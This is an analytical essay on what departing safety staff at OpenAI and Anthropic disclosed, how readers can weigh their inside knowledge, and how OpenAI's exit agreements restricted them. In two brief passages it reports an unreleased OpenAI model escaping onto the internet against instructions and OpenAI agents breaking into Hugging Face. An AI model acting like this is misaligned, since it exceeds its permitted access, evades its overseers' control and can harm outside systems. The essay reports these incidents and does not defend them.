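# What safety staff made public after leaving frontier AI labs, and what they could not say

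## Who left the frontier labs and what they published

In 2024 and 2025, several researchers who had worked on safety and policy at OpenAI left and began to write publicly about their work and their reasons for leaving. Some posted little more than a farewell message. Others started newsletters, wrote policy papers, published detailed forecasts of AI progress or testified before the US Congress. By 2026, researchers at Anthropic were also resigning publicly. These authors had seen things that outsiders had not, but many had signed contracts that limited what they could repeat, so it matters both what their texts added to public knowledge and what they left out.

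OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable general AI models. Google DeepMind and Meta compete with them. OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI). *End of an Era*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes the company's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

Safety staff at frontier labs do several different jobs. Some do alignment research, which looks for ways to keep an AI system working towards the goals its makers intend. William Saunders wrote in *William S's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that at OpenAI he helped to develop a method for using one language model to spot mistakes in another, then worked on explaining what goes on inside a model, and later managed a team of four that built a debugging tool for that purpose. Other staff test models for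 dangerous abilities, prepare product launches or work on policy. Miles Brundage, who led two policy teams at OpenAI, credited them in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* with starting the company's external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, and with driving its first system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model.

Work on distant risks overlaps with work on present products. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *Exodus at OpenAI* that some of the most effective ways to stop today's models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people whose main concern was future AGI.

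### The two teams that OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a team that would work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave the team four years to solve the problem and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it together, but both announced on 14 May 2024 that they were leaving. By 17 May, a little over ten months after announcing the team, OpenAI had dissolved it and was folding its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Goldman that some members had moved to other teams where they could pursue similar projects.

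The AGI Readiness team did policy research. As senior advisor for AGI readiness, Brundage advised executives and the board on whether OpenAI was ready to handle increasingly powerful systems and whether the rest of the world was. He announced his departure on Wednesday 23 October 2024 and left that Friday, according to Fortune (2024). The team disbanded. Its economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined other teams. Brundage worked on handing some projects to a new Mission Alignment group under Josh Achiam.

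Brundage reported this break-up himself, in a neutral tone. Rosie Campbell, who had worked closely with him on AGI readiness, was sadder about it. In her farewell message later that year, she told colleagues that she no longer saw a place inside the company for her kind of policy research. Her message is a useful reminder that moving people to other teams does not guarantee that anybody there wants the old work done.

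### The authors and their first public texts

The main authors, in order of departure:

| Author | Lab and role | Left | First public text | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, researcher and manager on Superalignment | February 2024 | Note giving his role and resignation date, by mid-May 2024 | Forum post |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, researcher on Superalignment | Spring 2024 (OpenAI dismissed him) | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Series of essays |
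| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | April 2024 | One-sentence reason for quitting, April 2024 | Forum profile |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-lead of Superalignment | May 2024 | "I resigned", 14 May 2024; his reasons, 17 May | Posts on X |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, senior advisor for AGI readiness | October 2024 | *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, 23 October 2024 | Newsletter essay |
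| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, policy researcher | Late 2024 | Her farewell message to colleagues, late 2024 | Online post |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety lead | Late 2024 | Announcement and warning, 27 January 2025 | Posts on X |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, earlier OpenAI; research on training models | September 2026 | Resignation statement, September 2026 | Long post on X |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, led transparency work on the safety team | By October 2026 | Essay in *The Atlantic*, October 2026 | Magazine essay |

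The time between leaving and explaining why varied. Leike explained after three days. Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024, and his forum note gave no reason. In July he told Business Insider that the company could not handle safety risks responsibly (*He quit OpenAI, branding it reckless*, 2024). By then he and twelve others had also signed a letter asking for principles that would let AI workers raise concerns. Nolan's *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (2025) reported that Adler, who had led safety work on product launches and speculative long-term systems, left in late 2024 and kept quiet until January 2025. OpenAI's exit agreements, which became public in May 2024, probably explain some of the earlier reluctance to speak.

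An author's first text can also be a poor guide to what they publish later. Kokotajlo at first published only one sentence, in his forum profile *Daniel Kokotajlo*, saying he had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. A year later the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he now directs, released *AI 2027*, a scenario that continues until AI systems are better than people at everything.

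Unlike the people who resigned over safety, Aschenbrenner left because OpenAI dismissed him, reportedly for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Readers may suspect a grievance in what he wrote afterwards, or may equally think he had less reason than others to be polite. Helen Toner, whom journalists often cite alongside these authors, sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. The board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors, and Toner lost her seat in the aftermath. A director sees how executives deal with the board but may never see how a safety test works, so her evidence complements the researchers' but is of a different kind.

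### How many safety staff left OpenAI

The best-known figure comes from an interview with Kokotajlo that Goldman published on 26 August 2024. Kokotajlo said that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and about 16 remained. That implies about 14 departures, or 47%, which Goldman's headline described as nearly half. Two months later, Obsolete reported it as more than half, which Kokotajlo's numbers do not support.

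Kokotajlo had left in April, four months before he gave the estimate, though he still had friends inside the company. He also decided who counted as working on AGI safety, and Goldman does not report what criteria he used. But much of the total can be checked. Goldman names eight people who left, including Jeffrey Wu, Collin Burns and the co-founder John Schulman, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Adding Kokotajlo himself and Saunders makes twelve, close to the fourteen his numbers imply.

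OpenAI did not initially respond to Goldman's request for comment. In a statement she added the next day, the company said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and called rigorous debate about risk crucial. OpenAI did not dispute the count in the part she quoted. Her article also mentions other staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models, the appointment that month of Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board, and the safety and security committee it had set up in May. OpenAI could have pointed to these in response, but none of them replaces a researcher on long-term risk.

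The company also grew quickly, from 770 employees at the time of the board crisis to about 1,700 in October 2024, according to Obsolete. Combined with Kokotajlo's figures, these totals imply that the AGI safety group shrank from roughly 4% of the company to about 1%. The comparison is only rough because the dates do not line up exactly, but the group's share of staff fell much more steeply than "nearly half" conveys.

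Whether that was a loss depends partly on one's view of the work. Goldman cites the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who think concern about AI as a threat to humanity is overblown. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues had been "individually giving up", without coordinating, but he said he could not speak for the reasons of all of them.

### Why most of the cases come from OpenAI

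OpenAI may have lost more safety staff than its rivals or quarrelled more with its safety staff, or journalists may have watched it more closely. The evidence for a higher rate of departure is thin, because nobody has compared Kokotajlo's count with similar counts for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. People were also leaving other parts of OpenAI. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* mentions the chief technology officer, the chief research officer and a vice president of research, who all announced their exits in September 2024. Four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 had 29 authors, and Obsolete found only five still at OpenAI, but conceded that five years is a very long time in a start-up.

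Some of the staff who left OpenAI described conflicts with the company. Kokotajlo told Goldman that his doubts predated the board crisis of November 2023, and that the removal of three directors focused on AGI safety had "sort of sealed the deal". Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, and Kokotajlo and Saunders wrote to the bill's sponsor that the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. But those who left were not a single faction. Brundage had been one of the first employees to sign the letter demanding Altman's return, and he left on friendly terms.

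Unhappy safety researchers at OpenAI could also resign in public and continue the same work at Anthropic, which had a more cautious reputation. Dario and Daniela Amodei had left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, reportedly after trying to push Altman out over safety concerns, an account that Anthropic disputes. Schulman joined Anthropic in August 2024, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, reports that several other former OpenAI employees did the same. It is less clear where unhappy researchers at Anthropic would have gone, and that may have kept some of them from publishing criticism.

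Press attention is the hardest of these to separate out, because outsiders learned most of what they know about the quarrels at OpenAI from the press. Brundage said OpenAI's high profile was one reason he found it hard to publish from inside. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, observes that most public criticism by departing researchers had been aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided it, but this covers only criticism that people chose to publish. On balance, conflict looks like the best-supported explanation, with publicity amplifying its effect. The scarcity of well-known texts by people who left Google DeepMind or Meta in those years is weak evidence that safety staff there were content.

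In February 2026, safety researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, as *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported. Coxon's resignation in September drew far more notice, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after his post. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he was not safety staff in the usual sense. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Robinson's *Atlantic* essay followed at the start of October. By then, employees at several of the top companies had been issuing warnings for weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Geoffrey Irving published a warning in *Time* the same weekend, as the Greek outlet Dnews reported in *Παραιτήθηκε επικεφαλής ασφαλείας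 της OpenAI*. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

Some of those who spoke out in 2026 had not left their labs. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that when Coxon resigned, two Anthropic team leaders, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of what he had written and kept their jobs.

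## What counts as insider knowledge in a published text

Not every sentence in a former employee's essay is inside information. One way to tell is to ask whether a well-informed outsider could have written the same sentence, on the same grounds, on the same day. If so, the sentence is ordinary commentary, however senior its author used to be. In July 2026 Steven Adler compared an accident with unreleased OpenAI models to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes him as a former OpenAI researcher, but anybody who had read about the accident could have made the comparison.

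"Well-informed" sets a high bar, because some outsiders know a lot about the labs. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 essay for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck describes himself as an outsider who reads the published work, hears the rumours and talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time. Some of them occasionally tell him things that sound like leaked trade secrets, so he may already know something that would surprise a newspaper reader. The date of a statement also matters, because a good deal of inside information later becomes public. So do the grounds for the statement, because outsiders sometimes guess right.

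Four kinds of content can pass this test. *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, has examples of most of them.

A specific fact is a non-public event, number or document that a reader could in principle check. Saunders told the senators that for long periods OpenAI had security holes that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal GPT-4, then its most advanced model. He gave no dates, but an investigator with access to the company's records could check this.

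A confirmation is an insider's assurance that something already reported or suspected is true. Saunders also told senators that the leaders of the Superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. This was a confirmation because Jan Leike had complained publicly about a shortage of computing power four months earlier.

Working knowledge is knowing how a task is really done, such as what a safety test costs and what it misses, and much of it is never written down. The testimony contains little of it; the closest example is Saunders's admission that his team had to work out its methods as it went along. Buck gives a better idea of what outsiders lack, noting that they know very little about how labs train a model's character or combine safety training with reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that makes models more capable.

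A judgement is an author's assessment of people, incentives or the future, formed partly by inside experience. Saunders said he had lost faith that OpenAI would make responsible decisions by itself. Many critics who had never worked there agreed, but Saunders had spent three years watching the company make decisions. By contrast, he was repeating a company announcement from a few days earlier when he told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model had reached gold-medal standard in a computer science competition.

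People who want lab staff to speak out tend to assume that departures release knowledge. The argument for that has four premises:

1. Labs know important things that outsiders do not.
2. The people who leave hold some of that knowledge.
3. Their texts convey it.
4. Readers can recognise it and have good reason to trust it.

If any of these fails, a resignation may still be news, but the public learns little from it about AI or about the lab.

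### How much the labs know that outsiders do not

Former OpenAI staff seemed to disagree in 2024 about how much insiders knew that the public did not. The Right to Warn letter, which Saunders signed, said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how adequate their protective measures are and how large the risks are. A few months later Brundage wrote that there "isn't actually a large gap" between the capabilities inside the labs and those the public could use.

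The two statements are compatible, because Brundage was talking only about capabilities and most of the letter's list concerns safeguards and risks. His claim was also easier to make because OpenAI had closed a big gap the month before by releasing o1, which it had kept secret for ten months by Buck's count. In the same essay, Brundage described a remaining gap in understanding. Lab staff had seen for some time that a model performs better with more computing power while answering, but public analysis of what this meant for policy had only just begun.

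Buck has made the best attempt to quantify the labs' information advantage. He imagines choosing between the private information he would get from a job at a frontier lab and a crystal ball that shows him what he would know anyway some months from now. He asks how many months ahead it would have to show for the two to be equally valuable, counting only information that helps make AI go well. His median guess is two and a half months. The lab employees he asked gave similar answers, though he did not survey them systematically.

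Buck's estimate that inside access is worth ten weeks of foresight compares the value of knowing what insiders know now with that of knowing what will be public later. It does not mean that every secret comes out after ten weeks, and Buck says himself that some of what insiders know never reaches him. A resignation letter published in March may therefore tell people things they would not have learned by the middle of May. The estimate also applies to someone with friends in the labs. A legislator or journalist would need to see much further ahead to match the value of inside access.

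Buck thinks the most important inside information concerns safety work: how labs train current models to behave, what goes wrong and how they deal with it. He puts early knowledge of capabilities second. His main examples are o1 and GPT-4. OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training run about seven months before releasing the model. He ranks algorithms last, partly because open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind the labs' own. He allows some exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which help to predict how models improve with more computing power and data. OpenAI and Anthropic staff knew these laws before DeepMind published them.

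One commenter on *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* questioned the low ranking for algorithms. The commenter had the impression that labs had successfully kept many trade secrets from public researchers, though much less successfully from one another, but could not reconcile this with the strength of open-weight models and suggested that perhaps the secrets did not matter much.

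### Whether the gap widened in 2026

Buck expected the labs' advantage to shrink in the short run, because competition would force them to release models quickly, and to grow again if one lab pulled far ahead with the help of its own AI. Within months, there were signs that the advantage was growing.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but declined to make it widely available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?*. Outsiders could still learn about the model from test results, which Anthropic published about a month after its staff began using it. The public learned of some other internal models through accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had hacked its way onto the internet and posted its own benchmark results there, against instructions, as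 Transformer reported.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff over about eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the report covers three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

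Outsiders could hardly have seen the acceleration from the models they were allowed to use. Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood and one of the best-informed outsiders, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. But outsiders also missed it partly because they did not believe what insiders told them. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier, and Zvi complains that people with inside information had been "shouting from the rooftops" without being believed.

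METR's chart of the models also allows a rough measurement of the gap. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* compares the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best public one for each day from late February to late September 2026. The average difference was about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, describes 8 points as similar to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about 8 points, or four months, since January. If the two indices are roughly comparable, 5 points would be about two and a half months of progress. This matches Buck's figure only by coincidence, because he was estimating the value of all kinds of inside information.

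The gap at Anthropic was therefore shorter than the seven months for GPT-4 or the ten for o1. It also had a more recent precedent. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Acharya and Delaney noted in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI was holding back another model, with gold-medal skill in mathematics, for months. Two things do look different in 2026. First, as Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, a delay of the same length hides more when progress speeds up. Second, the earlier delays ended in a release, whereas Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on a debate over whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Her sources are anonymous and give no scores, but METR's findings make it easier to believe their claim that far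 more powerful models exist at Anthropic.

Patel also expects the delays to get longer. Before a public release, a lab has to build filters against dangerous requests, make arrangements with cloud companies and satisfy its lawyers, which takes effort away from training the next model. A lab that cares most about its own research will be tempted to skip it.

The gap has widened most clearly, though, in evidence about safety and the pace of research. METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August, and told reporters that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" at the time (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). An earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, had also relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see, according to METR's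 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Brundage's remark may have been fair when he made it, but it was no longer accurate by late 2026.

### What a departing employee knows, and for how long

Employees don't know everything their lab knows, because labs restrict some projects to the people working on them. Nor does joining one lab reveal a competitor's secrets. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive, which still leaves a lot the employee never sees. Insiders can also fail to predict what will happen. The public reaction to ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it, and DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, was better than many employees of American labs had expected. One comment on *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* suggests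 that staff who are sure they hold the secret to some capability may even ignore good work done elsewhere.

But the gaps in what safety staff know are mostly in areas that matter less here. They worked in the area that Buck considers most important, and did the work themselves. Another commenter argues that someone who only reads a lab's internal documents learns much less than someone who can run experiments there or question the people who ran them. If so, a researcher who spent two years testing models leaves with knowledge that a leaked file would not contain.

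That knowledge starts losing value the day they leave, and technical knowledge loses it fastest. Rival labs make the same discoveries, the company releases the model, or someone publishes a paper. Buck's examples of important secrets, including the scaling laws and the method of training models to reason step by step, are now largely public. The four-month lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of the speed. However, their developers probably trained them partly on the output of closed models, so equal scores do not prove that those developers understand as much as the closed labs do. Someone who left in early 2024 had little to tell anyone in 2026 about the best training methods.

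Knowledge of how an organisation makes decisions stays useful for longer. Executives keep their habits, and the incentives that led to one rushed launch are usually still there for the next. Part of Saunders's remark about security holes is now dated, since hardly anyone would bother to steal GPT-4 today. But it is still worth knowing that a company could claim to take security seriously and leave its best model exposed for long periods, especially when the same company makes promises about a newer one.

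This kind of knowledge goes out of date, often suddenly, when the people in charge change. Because of OpenAI's growth and turnover in 2024, an account of its 2023 meetings should be read with some caution. Buck adds that such knowledge is particularly hard to generalise from one company to another.

### What gets into the text

Contracts and caution lead former staff to leave out specific facts first, because those are the easiest to identify as confidential. They can still publish their judgements, which reveal no document or number. The public may then get a conclusion without any of the evidence for it, which is hard to tell apart from an outsider's opinion.

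METR's experience at Anthropic shows that a published text can lack important evidence even when the company cooperates. METR's researchers submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let them publish their main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. In a post included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. His second reason deserves some weight, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to the people METR is worried about.

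A conclusion published without its evidence can still be informative if readers know what information the author had access to. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also listed the types of data it had seen, including scores for internal models and about fifteen staff interviews. Former employees rarely offer anything comparable, but a plain description of their job, such as "I ran these tests for two years," partly serves the same purpose by helping readers judge which of their opinions to take most seriously.

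### Reasons to trust or discount a former employee

To recognise inside knowledge, readers need to know what was already public. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who left Google DeepMind in July 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, said of himself and others who had quit, "we are saying there's smoke because there's smoke". But the example he gave, in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, was OpenAI's agents breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that independent investigators had already described publicly. His experience may well have helped him interpret the incident, but it was not how he knew about it.

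Former employees' accounts can also be biased for or against the company. Someone who leaves on good terms still has friends there. Brundage was sure that his work at OpenAI had contained some bias, and when he left, the company offered his next project funding and early access to models. He had not yet decided whether to accept. Someone who leaves angry may remember the worst and omit mitigating facts.

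Former employees who own shares in a lab can lose money if their criticism damages it, which makes their criticism more credible and their praise less so. But many go on to careers that benefit from public alarm. Adler, for example, co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI, and its work matters more if AI is dangerous. This does not make him wrong, since people who think AI is dangerous would naturally choose that kind of work.

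Mint's article on Mythos deals sensibly with a similar problem. Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it stood to gain from a reputation for building frighteningly capable models. But it also claimed to have found severe vulnerabilities in every major operating system, and companies including Google, a direct competitor, had joined its effort to fix such flaws. Anthropic's wish for publicity does not explain why Google took part. Readers can approach a resignation letter the same way, by looking for the parts that the author's interests cannot explain and for what other people did in response.

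Selection is a harder problem than dishonesty, because it can mislead readers even when every author is sincere. People who already fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, the most worried members are more likely to quit, and those who quit contentedly have little reason to write an essay. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Zvi, quotes David Robinson's resignation essay, in which he wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". That group excludes the people who stayed because they were satisfied, who may be far more numerous.

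One way to correct for this is to look for people who do not fit the pattern, such as Robinson, whom Zvi describes as not especially worried about human extinction. Another is to listen to those who stayed. The 1,300 lab employees who signed the letter of July 2026, and the two Anthropic team leaders who backed parts of Coxon's statement, had not selected themselves by quitting, although they had still chosen to speak. It would help most to know whether access to secret information changes people's minds. Buck reports that it moderately changed some employees' views of the risk that AI systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, while others said it made no great difference. That suggests that many leavers had much of their worry before they joined.

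All this affects some kinds of content much more than others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain lab has cut its safety testing. Of 100 labs like it, 30 have made cuts and 70 have not. A researcher then leaves the lab and complains in general terms that safety is no longer a priority. People say this for many reasons, so suppose departing researchers make this complaint at 60% of the labs that made cuts and 20% of those that did not. That is 18 labs with cuts and 14 without, so the chance that this lab cut its testing rises to 18 in 32, or about 56%.

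Suppose instead that the researcher gives a date and quotes a memo shortening the tests of a named model from six weeks to one. True details like this seldom get out, but false ones are much rarer because the company could easily disprove them. Say they come out of 30% of the labs that made cuts and 1% of the others. That gives 9 labs that made cuts and 0.7 that didn't, so the probability that this lab made cuts is about 93%. The vague complaint was three times as likely if the lab had made cuts, and the documented detail is thirty times as likely. Only this ratio affects the result, so a reader can multiply the starting odds of 3 to 7 by it to get 9 to 7 for the complaint or 90 to 7 for the documented detail.

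A grievance weakens a vague complaint as evidence much more than it weakens the memo. If the lab had fired the researcher, general complaints might come out of 40% of innocent labs instead of 20%, and the 56% would drop to about 39%. The memo would hold up better because anger does not make a forged document any easier to defend.

More complaints help only if they are independent. A second vague complaint would raise the 56% to about 79% if its author had seen different evidence, but would barely raise it if that author had mostly heard about the problem from the first.

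## What confidentiality and exit agreements forbade

Three contractual obligations could limit what a former employee of a frontier lab said, though press accounts often call all of them NDAs. The confidentiality agreement that employees sign on joining bars them from disclosing the company's non-public information. OpenAI's exit papers added a non-disparagement clause, which barred people who signed from criticising the company even on the basis of public information. The papers also required them to keep the terms secret. For each obligation, the table gives an invented example of a sentence it would have kept out of an essay.

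| Obligation | Sentence it blocks | Position at OpenAI after May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | "Managers cut our test of the new model from six weeks to one." | Still in force |
| Non-disparagement | "The safety report that OpenAI published last week is careless work." | Lifted for most people |
| Secrecy about the exit agreement | "I have promised never to criticise OpenAI, so don't read much into my silence." | Lifted for some, unclear for others |

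The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) used restate the duty of confidentiality very broadly. The protected information includes know-how, forecasts, policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies", and nobody may disclose any of it without written consent from the chief operating officer. Someone who followed this strictly could not write how many people had worked on a safety test. The duty covers nearly all specific facts and working knowledge. It also makes confirming a press report risky, because the person confirming it is drawing on what they learned at work.

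The non-disparagement clause, which has no end date, bans "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" that are "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A true statement could still breach it, because a statement generally has to be false to be defamatory but not to be derogatory.

Former employees disagreed about how much the exit papers prohibited. Several of them discussed it in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that tried to establish who had signed. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI employee who was head of research at METR, had assumed that the non-disparagement clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She later took legal advice and came to think the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. The agreement also banned interfering with OpenAI's relationships. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* interpreted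 this ban as covering anything that might damage OpenAI's business, which could include work on regulation. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, argued that it only stopped people from stealing business relationships. Hilton's reading fits the wording better, since the ban mentions employees, founders, suppliers and investors but not regulators. But an essay urging researchers not to work at OpenAI might still count as interfering with "prospective employees", and few people would want to risk that when the agreement made them liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur.

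Barnes thought confidentiality was a bigger obstacle than non-disparagement. She pointed out that criticism based on what someone saw inside the company already breaches the confidentiality agreement, so a non-disparagement clause further restricts only criticism based on public information.

The secrecy term let signatories discuss the agreement with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, and made them liable if any of those people passed it on. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, the Vox article that broke the story, that even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. The clause itself mentions only the agreement's "terms" and the settlement amount, but anybody who wrote "I agreed not to criticise OpenAI" would have revealed a term. Without such a statement, readers could not tell a contented former employee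 from a silenced one.

### OpenAI's exit procedure, step by step

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, a form of equity held through a separate company. Vested units are those an employee has earned, and people in Silicon Valley normally consider them as safe as salary already paid.

An employee who resigned received a letter saying that vesting would stop on their last day. Anyone with vested units had 60 days to sign a release of claims "in order to retain such Units". A release of claims is usually just a promise not to sue, so even someone who had read the equity documents carefully on joining might have expected nothing more.

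The General Release contained a promise not to sue, which covered wrongful termination, retaliation, whistleblowing and many other claims. It also included the non-disparagement clause and the secrecy term, and repeated the duty of confidentiality. In return, OpenAI offered only to let the employee keep units that had already vested. Even after the employee signed, OpenAI could take the units back and recover its legal costs if it later proved a breach.

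The letter allowed 60 days, but the release became void unless the employee signed it within seven. A second Vox article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, quotes OpenAI's replies to people who wanted more time to find a lawyer. When one asked for an extra week, a representative replied that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two weeks and was told that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

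Most people gave in, according to Vox. When one man refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new documents that left out the threat to cancel his units. It warned instead that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", in which a private company arranges for staff and former staff to sell their equity.

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock market, so somebody shut out of these sales could own units worth millions of dollars and be unable to turn them into cash. Excluding people from the sales could put almost as much pressure on them as taking back their vested equity, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's.

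This power came from the documents of the companies that hold the equity. One of them, OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), states on its title page that the duty to OpenAI's mission takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. Vox found that the holding company's documents also gave it absolute discretion over who could take part in share sales and allowed it to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed.

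Altman said in May 2024 that he had not known about the threat to vested equity. But he had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, and all three signatures on the page that Vox saw were his. He may still not have known, since chief executives often sign long legal documents without studying them. Jason Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. The delay is harder to explain in his case, because he was OpenAI's general counsel when he signed the exit letter, which contained the threat in a single plain sentence.

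### What Kokotajlo gave up and what he kept

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing the exit agreement. He estimated that the equity he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, with the equity counted in the total. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he did not yet know what he would want to say and was a little scared of media attention.

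Refusing to sign gave him less freedom than the money at stake might suggest, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still applied. He could still publish his judgement of the company, as he did when he wrote in his forum profile that he had lost confidence in it. Because he had never accepted the secrecy term either, he could also confirm publicly that leaving without signing meant giving up a large sum. That helped Piper's story, because people who had signed could not confirm this openly.

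Kokotajlo did not lose his vested units in the end. On 23 May 2024, OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, saying that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units "regardless of whether you executed the Agreement". The loss he expected in April is still what matters for judging his sincerity, because he had no way of knowing that OpenAI would back down a month later.

### The retreat of May 2024

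OpenAI backed down in stages. After Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Altman apologised the next day and invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him.

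On 22 May 2024, after Vox had obtained the documents, OpenAI promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from the clauses they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that current staff also received notice of the change.

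The emails to former employees differed, and some recipients compared them under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. One version stated that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". This applied to the whole agreement, presumably including the secrecy term, but left it in place. Another version, sent to somebody who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, released that person only from the non-disparagement clause and a ban on soliciting.

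The person who got the narrower email realized that announcing the release would reveal the agreement, which they still had to keep secret. They asked OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention it and received it, but suspected that other people might be keeping quiet for the same reason. Barnes questioned whether an email from OpenAI was enough, because the General Release allows changes only in a document that both sides have signed. This probably matters little in practice, because OpenAI would have to sue someone for criticism that it had told them, and the press, they were free to make.

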